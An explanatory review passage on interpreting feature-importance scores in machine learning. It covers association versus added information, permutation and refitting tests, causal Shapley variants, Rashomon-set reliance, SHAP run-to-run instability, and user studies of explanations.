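- *Association.* Knowing a patient's blood pressure, and nothing else, helps to predict the disease.
- *Added information.* Knowing it helps even when all the other measurements are available.
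- *Cause.* Changing a patient's blood pressure would change the risk of disease.

None of these claims implies the others. A feature can be associated with an outcome without adding information, as with the noisy biomarker, and can add information without being associated with the outcome by itself, as with the two coins. A symptom may be associated with a disease and add information about it, but as Ewald and colleagues point out, treating the symptom doesn't affect the disease.

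### Association and added information

Ewald and colleagues work out which scores support a claim that a feature is associated with the outcome and which support a claim that it adds information about the outcome, and no single score can settle both claims.

A feature can have high permutation importance even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose X1 and Y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. The model is f = x1 − x2. On real rows it always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its average squared error is 1, the variance of Y. After X1 is shuffled, it no longer matches X2, and the predictions have a variance of 2. The average squared error rises to 3, so X1 has a permutation importance of 2. This score reflects the model's reliance on X1 to cancel X2, not a relationship between X1 and Y.

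Even when features are independent of each other, permutation importance doesn't necessarily show that a feature is associated with the outcome. The two coins are independent, yet each has a permutation importance of 0.5. Permutation importance does show association if the feature is independent of the others among rows with the same outcome. The coins don't meet this condition, because among rows where they differ, one coin determines the other.

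Conditional permutation replaces a feature's values with draws from similar rows. If those draws come from the right distribution, a nonzero score is evidence that the feature adds information, whether the model is good or bad. For example, if blood pressure adds no information about the outcome beyond the other measurements, the altered rows, outcomes included, follow the same distribution as the real ones, so any model has the same expected loss on both. Refitting the model without the feature requires further assumptions to support the same claim, because the second model can be worse than the first for reasons unrelated to the missing feature.

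| Score | What a value other than zero shows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Association | The feature is independent of the others among rows with the same outcome |
| Gain from a model with only this feature | Association | Best possible model |
| Conditional permutation | Added information | None on the model |
| Refitting without the feature | Added information | Best possible models with and without the feature |
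| SAGE, conditional sampling | The feature adds information to at least one set of other features, possibly an empty one | Best possible model |
| SAGE, marginal sampling | No general rule | |

These statements apply to exact scores, and an estimate from a finite dataset is almost never exactly zero. The table also leaves out inclusion frequency, because Ewald and colleagues study only scores based on loss. In the worked example, where Y = 2·X1 + X3, the one-split forest used X2 but never X3. Both features are associated with Y, but only X3 adds information, so a split count is a poor guide to whether a feature is associated with Y or adds information about it.

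A score of zero is harder to interpret. In the worked example, X2 has a permutation importance of 0, although its correlation with Y is 0.80. The choice of loss can also hide a relationship. Suppose the average of Y equals X2, and X1 sets how widely Y varies around that average. Under squared error, the best prediction is X2 whatever the value of X1, so altering X1 does not change the loss, even though X1 affects how likely an extreme outcome is.

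Logarithmic loss, also known as cross-entropy, avoids this problem by scoring the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The best model then has to describe the whole distribution of Y. With such a model, a zero from conditional permutation or refitting shows that the feature adds nothing. Drawing the same conclusion from a zero in permutation importance still requires assumptions about how the features are related.

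Some questions fall between association and added information, such as whether a cheap pair of biomarkers could replace an expensive one. *Relative feature importance* addresses this by drawing the expensive biomarker's values from patients matched only on the cheap pair. For questions about association alone, Ewald and colleagues suggest that a direct statistical test may be more suitable than a complicated importance score.

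### When permutation and refitting disagree

Ewald and colleagues checked their results on 10,000 simulated rows with five features. X1, X3 and X5 were independent, X2 was an almost exact copy of X1, and X4 was a slightly noisier copy of X3. The outcome was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus a little noise, so X1 and X2 were unrelated to it. Both a random forest and a linear model with products of features as extra terms explained more than 99% of the variance on test rows.

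The linear model nevertheless contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. When two columns are nearly identical, the training rows determine the sum of their weights well but the difference poorly, so noise can give them large weights that cancel out. Shuffling X1 stops the cancellation. If we ignore the product terms, the formula 2·b²·Var(X) gives a rise in loss of about 0.26, roughly 25 times the model's loss of 0.0103. Permutation importance therefore marked X1 and X2 as relevant. It also missed X3, which is associated with the outcome, presumably because the models relied on X4 instead. Models trained on one feature at a time correctly identified X3, X4 and X5.

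Under conditional permutation and refitting, only X5 appeared to add information. Ewald and colleagues treat this as the right answer, but X4 must add a little, because it appears in the formula for the outcome and X3 doesn't determine X4 exactly. With so little noise in X4, its conditional permutation score should be only about 1% of X5's, which is easy to miss.

The same two scores, permutation and refitting, ranked the features of the bicycle-rental forest differently. Ewald and colleagues take the refitting scores as evidence that season and temperature, among other features, add information. They conclude less from the permutation scores, because a feature at the top of that ranking may only share information with other features. But the conclusion from refitting requires the best possible models, and a forest with default settings may not be the best possible even if it predicts well.

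### Tests and confidence intervals

A score can differ from zero because the test or training rows happened to be unusual. The refitting test by Lei and colleagues addresses the test rows. If a feature makes no difference, the model refitted without it should have the larger error about half the time. The result applies only to models trained on that particular training set. Williamson and colleagues use cross-validation to get confidence intervals that also account for the choice of training rows.

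An analyst can also compute permutation importance for many models, each trained on a different random part of the data. These models share training rows, so their scores are more alike than independent scores would be, and an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio widens it. Burk and colleagues applied the correction to boosted trees in their noisy version of the worked example. The loss in R² from shuffling X2 was only 0.001, but its interval excluded zero. X2 adds no information in this example by construction, so the result is good evidence only that the trained models use X2 slightly.

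Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, propose a test for added information that doesn't require retraining. Their score, the *conditional predictive impact*, is the average rise in loss when a knockoff, an artificial copy of the feature, replaces the original. For each held-out row, the analyst subtracts the loss with the real feature from the loss with the knockoff. If the n differences have a standard deviation of s, then

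t = (average difference) / (s/√n).

With 400 rows, an average difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 3. If the usual assumptions hold, a useless feature would produce a t of 3 or more about 0.1% of the time.

Burk and colleagues used random forests to run the conditional predictive impact test and a refitting test on the same simulated task. Neither X2 nor the unrelated fourth feature, X4, adds information. The conditional predictive impact test gave non-significant p-values of 0.11 for X2 and 0.40 for X4, while the refitting test gave about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻³³.

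The refitting score for X4 was tiny, 0.004 compared with 0.753 for X1. The small p-value shows that the forest without X4 was less accurate than the one with it. But deleting a column changes how a forest grows, including how many features it considers at each split, and this probably explains the difference. So a test that compares two particular models can give a very small p-value for a useless feature, which could mislead a reader who wants to know about the data.

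Testing many features also produces false findings. If 100 features are useless and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear significant. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the expected share of false findings in exploratory work, and using a stricter correction when the aim is to avoid any false finding.

#### Why the usual test fails for useless features

A t-test relies on the average difference following a bell curve. This normally holds in large samples, but it can fail for a feature that adds nothing, because the differences shrink towards zero as the model improves and depends less on that feature. In the worked example, f does not use X2, so every difference is 0 and t is 0/0. In a real model, fitting errors produce tiny differences, and their average need not follow the usual bell curve.

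The test is therefore least reliable for the features it is meant to rule out. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) say in *Semi-knockoffs* that the problem affects both refitting and conditional permutation. It should also affect the t-test for conditional predictive impact, although Watson and Wright report that their procedures controlled false positives in simulations.

Earlier remedies make it harder to detect real effects. One computes the two losses on separate data, which restores the missing variation but leaves fewer rows for each loss. Another adds an artificial amount to the variance, which makes the test very conservative.

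Semi-knockoffs avoid the problem by comparing two artificial versions of the feature, instead of comparing an artificial version with the real one.

1. Make one artificial version by residual shuffling, with a prediction of the feature from all the others.
2. Make the other in the same way, but use the outcome as an extra input to the prediction.
3. Run the model on every row with each version and record the two losses.
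4. Test whether the version made without the outcome tends to have the higher loss, using a test based on signs or ranks instead of a t-test.

If the feature adds no information about the outcome, the outcome also adds no information about the feature, so the versions of the feature made with and without the outcome have the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the higher loss. If the feature does add information, the version made with the outcome is closer to the real values. In the worked example, Y and X3 determine X1 exactly, so the version of X1 made with the outcome has a loss of 0, while the version made without it has an average loss of 1.52.

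Because neither version is the real feature, the analyst can use the same rows to train the model and run the test, which helps most when data are scarce. Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran simulations with 300 rows and 50 features. In one, an important feature was strongly correlated with a useless one, and semi-knockoffs with five shuffles per row detected the important feature more often than any other method they tried. They also added a useless feature to a breast-cancer dataset, where semi-knockoffs flagged features as important while controlling the error rate for the useless one.

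The exact guarantee applies only if the analyst knows the correct prediction formulas for steps 1 and 2. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, with estimated formulas, the two sets of losses approach the same distribution under certain conditions. However, part of their argument that the test stays valid is a conjecture.

### Why the scores don't identify causes

If the equation in the worked example describes a real mechanism, the effect of X2 on Y depends on why X1 and X2 are correlated. If X2 affects X1, then raising X2 by 1 raises Y by 1.8, and X1 is called a *mediator* because it passes on the effect. If something else causes both X1 and X2, that common cause is a *confounder*, and raising X2 doesn't change Y. The weather is the confounder for the two thermometers, and heating one with a match doesn't change the reading on the other.

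Both situations can produce exactly the same data, and therefore the same fitted model. Every score in the three families is a calculation from the data and the model, so X2 gets the same scores whether its true effect is 1.8 or 0:

| Score for X2 | X1 is a mediator | X1 and X2 have a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0 |
| Refitting | 0 | 0 |
| Split share, two features considered per tree | 1/3 | 1/3 |
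| Shapley share of explained variance | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| True effect on Y of raising X2 by 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

More rows would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution. A better test for added information would not help either, because X2 adds none in both cases, even though it is a cause in one of them. A feature can also add information without being a cause. If a dataset on lung cancer doesn't record smoking, yellow fingers will probably help to predict the disease, but removing the stains won't prevent it.

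Burk and colleagues say that importance doesn't imply a causal effect. To learn about causes, an analyst needs experiments or knowledge of how the features affect one another. Tests for added information can provide some of this knowledge. Watson and Wright note that causal-discovery software uses the same kind of test to decide which features may have a direct connection. Under its assumptions, the software can narrow down the possible causal structures, but several often remain. For example, whether X2 affects X1 or X1 affects X2, the tests would show that X2 adds nothing once X1 is known.

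### Adding causal knowledge to Shapley values

If an analyst already knows how the features affect one another, Shapley values can take this into account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value of a coalition to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(XS = xS)].

The "do" means setting the known features by hand and letting the consequences follow. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but heating a thermometer doesn't change the season. Under marginal sampling, by contrast, setting the season doesn't change the temperature column.

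Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. With marginal sampling, a 13-degree day in autumn gets the same explanation as a 13-degree day in winter, although that temperature is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season some credit for its effect on temperature. They can also separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. Marginal sampling includes only direct effects, so a genetic marker that acts entirely through other features gets no credit.

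*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) instead uses causal knowledge to choose the orders in which features join. It keeps conditional sampling but drops the symmetry condition, so the analyst can average over only those orders in which causes join before their effects. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this works with partial knowledge. If the analyst knows only that age comes before everything else, the average covers every order that starts with age.

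For the row (1, 1, 1) in the worked example, X3 gets a score of 1 under all these methods. The scores for X1 and X2 are:

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 affects X1 | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| X1 affects X2 | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Confounder | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2 and 0 |

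The ordinary versions give the same scores for all three structures. Asymmetric values credit X2 when there is a confounder, because neither feature comes before the other and conditional sampling still uses X2 to infer X1. Causal values avoid this mistake. When X2 affects X1, asymmetric values give X2 all of its indirect effect, while causal values split that effect between the two features. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice depends on the context, since people often give most of the credit or blame to the root cause of a chain of events.

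Without symmetry, the scores can depend on the causal order the analyst declares, even when the earlier feature has no effect on the later one. When the two coins differ, each normally gets a score of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5, even though the first coin has no effect on the second.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to whole features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, adds the arrows one at a time, and an arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows. A cause's arrow to another feature can come early in the order and its arrow to the prediction later, so the cause can share in gains that asymmetric values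 give entirely to its effects. For the coins with the empty link, the DAG-SHAP scores are 0.17 and 0.33, so the link still changes the scores, but less than it changes the asymmetric ones.

Sun and colleagues also give an example in which X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus an independent amount from the same range, and the output is the larger of the two. For X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and a baseline of 0, causal Shapley values are 0.75 and 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5. They argue that X1 deserves more because it also contributes to X2. However, the average output is 1, and with that as the baseline, the causal values are 0.25 and 0.75 and the DAG-SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5. DAG-SHAP then still gives X1 more credit than causal Shapley values do, but no longer ranks it above X2.

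In tests on one simulated and two real datasets, DAG-SHAP came closest to the benchmark scores. On census data with a neural network, its average error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values. No independent source of correct scores exists, and Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting features into copies and applying asymmetric causal values to them. The results measure how well DAG-SHAP matches its designers' idea of a fair division, and people who prefer another division needn't accept the benchmark.

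All these methods take causal knowledge as an input and can't check it. The software package *shapr* (2025), for example, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering and, for causal values, to specify which groups of features have a confounder. An analyst who draws the arrow between X1 and X2 in the wrong direction gets scores that add up correctly and look just as plausible.

Even with the right graph, the scores explain the model's prediction, not the outcome. If a model diagnoses a disease from a symptom, setting the symptom by hand changes the diagnosis, so the symptom gets a nonzero causal Shapley value even though the patient's health stays the same. Sun and colleagues describe a related method, do-Shapley, that replaces the prediction in the value function with the outcome and would give the symptom a value of 0.

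## Whether scores agree across models, methods and repeated runs

Two analysts who score the same features on the same data can get different results if they train different models, use different methods, or draw different random samples. Some of these disagreements are errors that more computation would remove, but others reveal something about the data.

### Models that predict equally well

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each analyse a single model can draw different conclusions from the same data. Researchers can find out how much those conclusions could differ by examining the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class that performs nearly as well as the best one.

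Fisher and colleagues choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and include every model f in the class for which

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε.

The reference model can be the best one the analyst has found, or a rule already in use, such as a flowchart in an emergency room. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance (loss after shuffling the feature, divided by original loss) across the set of good models. Every good model relies on the feature if the lowest value is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the highest value is close to 1.

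In the worked example, Y = 2·X1 + X3, and X1 and X2 correlate at 0.9. Suppose the class contains every weighted sum of the three features and ε is 0.1, so each model in the set explains at least 98% of the variance in Y. Two models in the set are 1.29·x1 + 0.71·x2 + x3 and 2.71·x1 − 0.71·x2 + x3. The table gives the rise in loss after shuffling rather than the ratio, which is undefined for a model with no error.

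| Feature or group | Score in f = 2·x1 + x3 | Lowest score in the set | Highest score in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| X2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| X3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| X1 and X2 together | 8 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

X1 has a wide range because shifting weight between X1 and X2 has little effect on a model's predictions. If the two features were independent, the range would be only 6.7 to 9.3.

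Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the program, so they trained their own models to predict its violent-recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their Rashomon set included models with a loss up to about 10% above that of the reference model.

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over the set | 95% interval for the range |
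|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raised the loss of any good model by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raised it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which they can't test. The conclusion also doesn't rule out racial bias. They point out that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime.

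### Resampling the data as well

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change a great deal when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 rows and found the Rashomon set of good models for each. The smallest set had ten models and the largest had more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a model can perform well without it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

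Their method therefore combines the Rashomon set with resampling.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows.
2. Find every model whose loss on that sample is within ε of the best.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of these models, using any score with a bounded range.
4. Repeat for many samples.

For any number k, the Rashomon importance distribution is

RID(k) = average over the samples of (the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most k).

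If that share is 20% in one sample, 50% in another and 80% in a third, RID(k) is the average, 50%. Each sample counts equally, whether it has ten good models or ten thousand. With 738 samples, the estimate of RID(k) has a 95% chance of being within 5 percentage points of the value that unlimited resampling would give.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with known formulas. They calculated an interval for each feature's importance from one training dataset and checked whether it contained that feature's importance in the true formula on 500 new datasets. It did 95% of the time. For each of the other methods they compared, including one that used the Rashomon set without resampling, the interval for at least one feature almost never contained the true value.

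Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that help predict how active HIV is in infected cells, using 14,614 cells and short decision trees. The gene with the strongest result, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of having positive importance. No earlier publication had connected it with HIV. Most good models made helpful use of the gene, but a model could usually be good without it. Averaged over the samples, about a fifth of the good models made no helpful use of it, and in 96.2% of samples the range of importance included zero. The results are therefore weaker than Donnelly and colleagues suggest when they describe them as evidence that good models need the gene, though they may still justify an experiment.

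The main limitation is computational. At the time, researchers could find complete Rashomon sets only for decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, even finding the lowest and highest reliance on a feature was an unsolved problem for neural networks.

### Running SHAP again on the same model

SHAP scores can change even if the model and the row stay the same, because most SHAP software uses random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how much the scores change in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). They used one random seed for training and another to choose the background rows that fill in for absent features. They changed only the training seed to measure the effect of retraining, and only the background seed to measure the effect of the explanation software.

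KernelSHAP can also sample coalitions at random, and the second seed doesn't fully control the sampling. But three of the four main datasets have at most ten features, so the software could evaluate every coalition. On those datasets, differences between runs on the same model probably come mainly from the background rows.

Each run used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP tutorials, and Hwang and colleagues compared five runs for every row they explained. These are the results for a neural network called FT-Transformer, with the trained model held fixed:

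| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Pairs of runs with different features in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed among the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. On a fourth dataset, about income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on a few hundred rows depends more on the details of training.

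The scores usually changed little between runs, but the rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two runs gave the same top three features. Savings status ranked between first and fourth, the amount of credit between first and sixth, and the number of existing credits between second and eleventh. Most applicants had steadier explanations. For the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

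A larger background sample reduces disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 lowered the disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to almost zero. On German Credit, using all the training rows still left 9% to 13% disagreement for neural networks, because the software evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions that 16 features can form. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators for every model, including trees. An analyst with a tree ensemble can instead run TreeSHAP with a fixed background dataset and get the same scores every time.

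Scores that vary less between runs aren't necessarily better. Some analysts save time by replacing the background rows with 100 typical points found by a clustering algorithm. This made the runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the distribution that the scores refer to. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full background data in 89% of comparisons using the clustered points, but in only 6% using 100 randomly chosen rows.

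The same caution applies to reliability scores for explanations. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index equal to 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the input, the features, the model or the data. A method that gave every feature the same score in every case would have a perfect index of 1. Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement tests of correctness, not replace them.

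### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they regard as a disagreement between explanations, and turned the answers into numerical measures. Feature agreement compares the top features of two explanations, and rank agreement also compares their order. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. Krishna and colleagues call for better ways to judge explanations, so that practitioners know which to rely on when two conflict.

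The worked example shows why no general rule can identify the best method. Permutation importance ranks the features X1, X3, X2, while refitting ranks them X3, X1, X2, so the two methods have the same top two features in opposite order. SAGE with conditional sampling ranks them X1, X2, X3 and shares only one of its top two features with refitting. All of these scores are exact, so none of the disagreement is due to estimation error.

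The two kinds of conflict differ in whether unlimited computation would remove them. Two KernelSHAP runs with different samples of background rows estimate the same quantity, so a difference between them is sampling error. Permutation and refitting would still disagree because they measure different quantities. An exact result can also depend on something irrelevant to the question, such as the order of a tree's splits in path-dependent TreeSHAP.

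The Amazon paper *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, by Wang, Mao and colleagues, describes a conflict with more than one of these causes. The researchers trained boosted trees on 1,470 employee records to predict who would leave a company. They ranked 52 features by permutation importance and by mean absolute SHAP value, which they computed with both versions of TreeSHAP. Satisfaction with the working environment ranked second by permutation importance, third by SHAP with marginal sampling, and 27th by path-dependent SHAP.

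Wang and colleagues treat the permutation ranking as the truth and recommend the marginal-sampling version of SHAP because it comes closer to that ranking than the path-dependent version does. The difference is small. In their top-ten lists, marginal sampling shares four features with permutation, and the path-dependent version shares three. The two versions of SHAP share only two with each other.

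Permutation importance is not a suitable standard for judging SHAP. Wang and colleagues measured it by the loss of accuracy, so a feature that shifts the predicted probabilities without changing any yes-or-no prediction can have a large SHAP value and no permutation importance. Monthly income ranked first by SHAP with marginal sampling but was not in the permutation top ten, and both results could be correct. The permutation top ten also included the employee number, which looks like an identification code and would be strange in a true ranking.

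The low rank that path-dependent SHAP gives environment satisfaction may well be an artefact, but the paper's explanation for it is weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method moved credit from environment satisfaction to three correlated job roles. The correlations they report are between 0.011 and 0.013, which is practically zero. The order of the splits in the trees could still matter, but correlations this small can't explain a fall from second place to 27th.

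*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, which is to change the model so that the methods agree. A developer can control the amount of disagreement during training. This could be useful where people will see explanations from several sources, but agreement between two methods is not evidence that either answers the user's question.

### Averaging the scores or averaging the models

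Averaging several runs is a good way to reduce sampling error. If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, the average of five runs on separate sets of 100 background rows exactly equals the result of one run on all 500, because a coalition's value is an average over background rows. The extra computing time is often acceptable for a single decision. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one applicant would take less than a minute. They recommend reporting each feature's median score, its range of ranks and how often it reaches the top three.

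Averaging across methods is harder to justify. The average of a permutation score and a refitting score measures neither reliance nor replaceability.

Averaging several models' scores usually gives a different result from scoring the model that averages their predictions. For example, if X2 is an exact copy of X1, the permutation scores of the models 2·x1 + x3 and 2·x2 + x3 average to 4, 4 and 2 for X1, X2 and X3. Averaging the two models' predictions gives the model x1 + x2 + x3, whose scores are 2, 2 and 2.

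Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that an analyst who wants to learn about the data should average the models' predictions before scoring importance, rather than average the scores of separate models. Suppose the best possible model has a loss of 2 with a feature and 3 without it, so the true refitting score is 1. If real models have losses of 2.4 and 3.6, the measured score is 1.2. Training many such pairs and averaging their scores still gives about 1.2, because the excess losses don't average out. Averaging the predictions reduces the excess loss, because one model's overestimates partly cancel another's underestimates.

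For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive the size of the improvement. If B models have predictions that correlate at ρ, then, apart from sampling error,

error of the averaged model's score = (average error of the separate scores) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B).

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the score of 1.2 would become 1.11. More varied models give a larger improvement, but averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

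The same argument applies to SAGE, which also compares losses for different sets of known features. It hardly applies to permutation importance or its conditional version. Both are calculated by running the same model on real and altered rows and subtracting the losses, so most of the model's excess loss cancels out.

The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. Paillard and colleagues used three simulated problems with 20 features each, and repeated each test 100 times. For refitting and SAGE, explaining the averaged model gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better than averaging the scores did. For conditional permutation, the two approaches gave almost the same results. Averaging the scores sometimes reduced the variation between repetitions more, but the scores then had a larger systematic error.

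They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models accounted for 54% of the variance on average, and the averaged model for 62%. Both approaches identified leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Only the averaged model gave clear refitting scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass. The averages of the separate scores for these two proteins had error bars that largely overlapped zero. The averaged model's result is encouraging, though nobody knows the true scores in these data. The ten models also had very different settings, including learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some probably predicted poorly, which would favour averaging the predictions.

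Whether to average the models therefore depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Paillard and colleagues want to measure a feature's importance to the best possible prediction, and a more accurate model gets closer to that. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model the bank actually used, which an average of ten other models can't provide. Someone who wants to know how far good models can differ needs a range, because averaging removes the differences. However, in simulations by Fisher and colleagues, intervals based on model class reliance were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals, although they remained valid when the models were linear and the true relationship was moderately curved.

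### When the data can't tell two features apart

Some instability remains after an analyst removes the sampling error, and it can be the correct result. Fisher and colleagues say that model class reliance should be wide when features carry redundant information, because good models can rely on any of them.

In the worked example, replacing X1 with X2 gives the model 2·x2 + x3, which has a loss of 8·(1 − r) if the two features correlate at r. At r = 0.9 the loss is 0.8, too high for a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.1. At r = 0.99 it is 0.08, so the set contains a good model that ignores X1. Someone who saw only X1's score of 8 would not know that this model exists. A biologist studying two genes this closely correlated should not conclude that the first matters and the second doesn't, even if the score is steady across repeated runs on one model.

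A group score can help identify this situation. At a correlation of 0.9, the permutation score of X1 ranges from 3.5 to 14.3 across the good models, but the score for shuffling X1 and X2 together ranges only from 6.7 to 9.3. The pair clearly matters, but the data don't determine how to divide the credit between X1 and X2. If the joint score were equally unstable, the analyst would have to look for another cause, such as too few rows or a third related feature.

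Collecting more rows of the same kind helps only if the two features differ enough for the model to separate their effects, so it never helps when they are exact copies. The analyst can report the pair as one feature, or collect data in which the two vary separately, for example by moving one of the thermometers to another town.

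## Whether the scores help the people who use them

The best way to test whether contribution scores help people is to have them do the same task with and without the scores. Researchers have run few such experiments, and nearly all of them test SHAP or similar scores for single predictions, using tabular data rather than text or images. Hardly any test inclusion frequency.

### Deciding a single case

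In a recent experiment reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases from five datasets were risky. The datasets covered card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. Participants always saw the model's risk score. In most cases they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The other cases had no explanation, for comparison. Across 3,735 reviews, the researchers varied how they filled in absent features when calculating the Shapley values, but kept the screen design the same.

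The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of reporting high confidence to 61%. In the table, the baseline for accuracy and confidence is the cases without an explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
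| With each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Evenly from the range of possible values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal sampling, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases that get a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

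None of the accuracy results differs from 1 by more than chance could explain, but several versions clearly raised people's confidence. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, which is undue reliance on a machine's output. They base this on the gap between confidence and accuracy rather than on a count of how often people followed a wrong prediction. A moderate benefit to accuracy also remains possible, since the 95% interval for the version with the best accuracy result runs from about 0.8 to 1.7.

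The approximations may also have affected the results. To produce the charts quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. The network's top feature matched the one from a slower KernelSHAP calculation an average of only 63% of the time for conditional sampling and 53% for the altered cases. These two versions raised people's confidence the most even though their charts often had the wrong feature at the top, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the type of Shapley value.

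Standard benchmark scores did not predict which explanations people would find clear. One benchmark removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Explanations made by filling in zeros did best on it, yet people rated them the most confusing. Another benchmark adds the top features back and measures how quickly the model regains certainty. The last version in the table did best on that one and also concentrated its scores on the fewest features, but people found it confusing too. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each case, no benchmark was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

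*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such benchmarks disagree because a list of features can mean different things. It may mean that the prediction would change without these features, which a benchmark can test by removing them, or that these features are enough to support the prediction, which a benchmark can test by keeping only them. An analyst therefore has to decide which claim matters before choosing a benchmark.

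Earlier trials with fraud analysts also found little benefit. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professionals reviewed real transactions from an online retailer, chosen because the retailer's random forest gave uncertain predictions for them. Half were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone and 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, which is about as good as guessing. Adding SHAP raised accuracy to 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Decisions took 46 seconds with SHAP and 60 with the data alone, but the score without SHAP saved just as much time.

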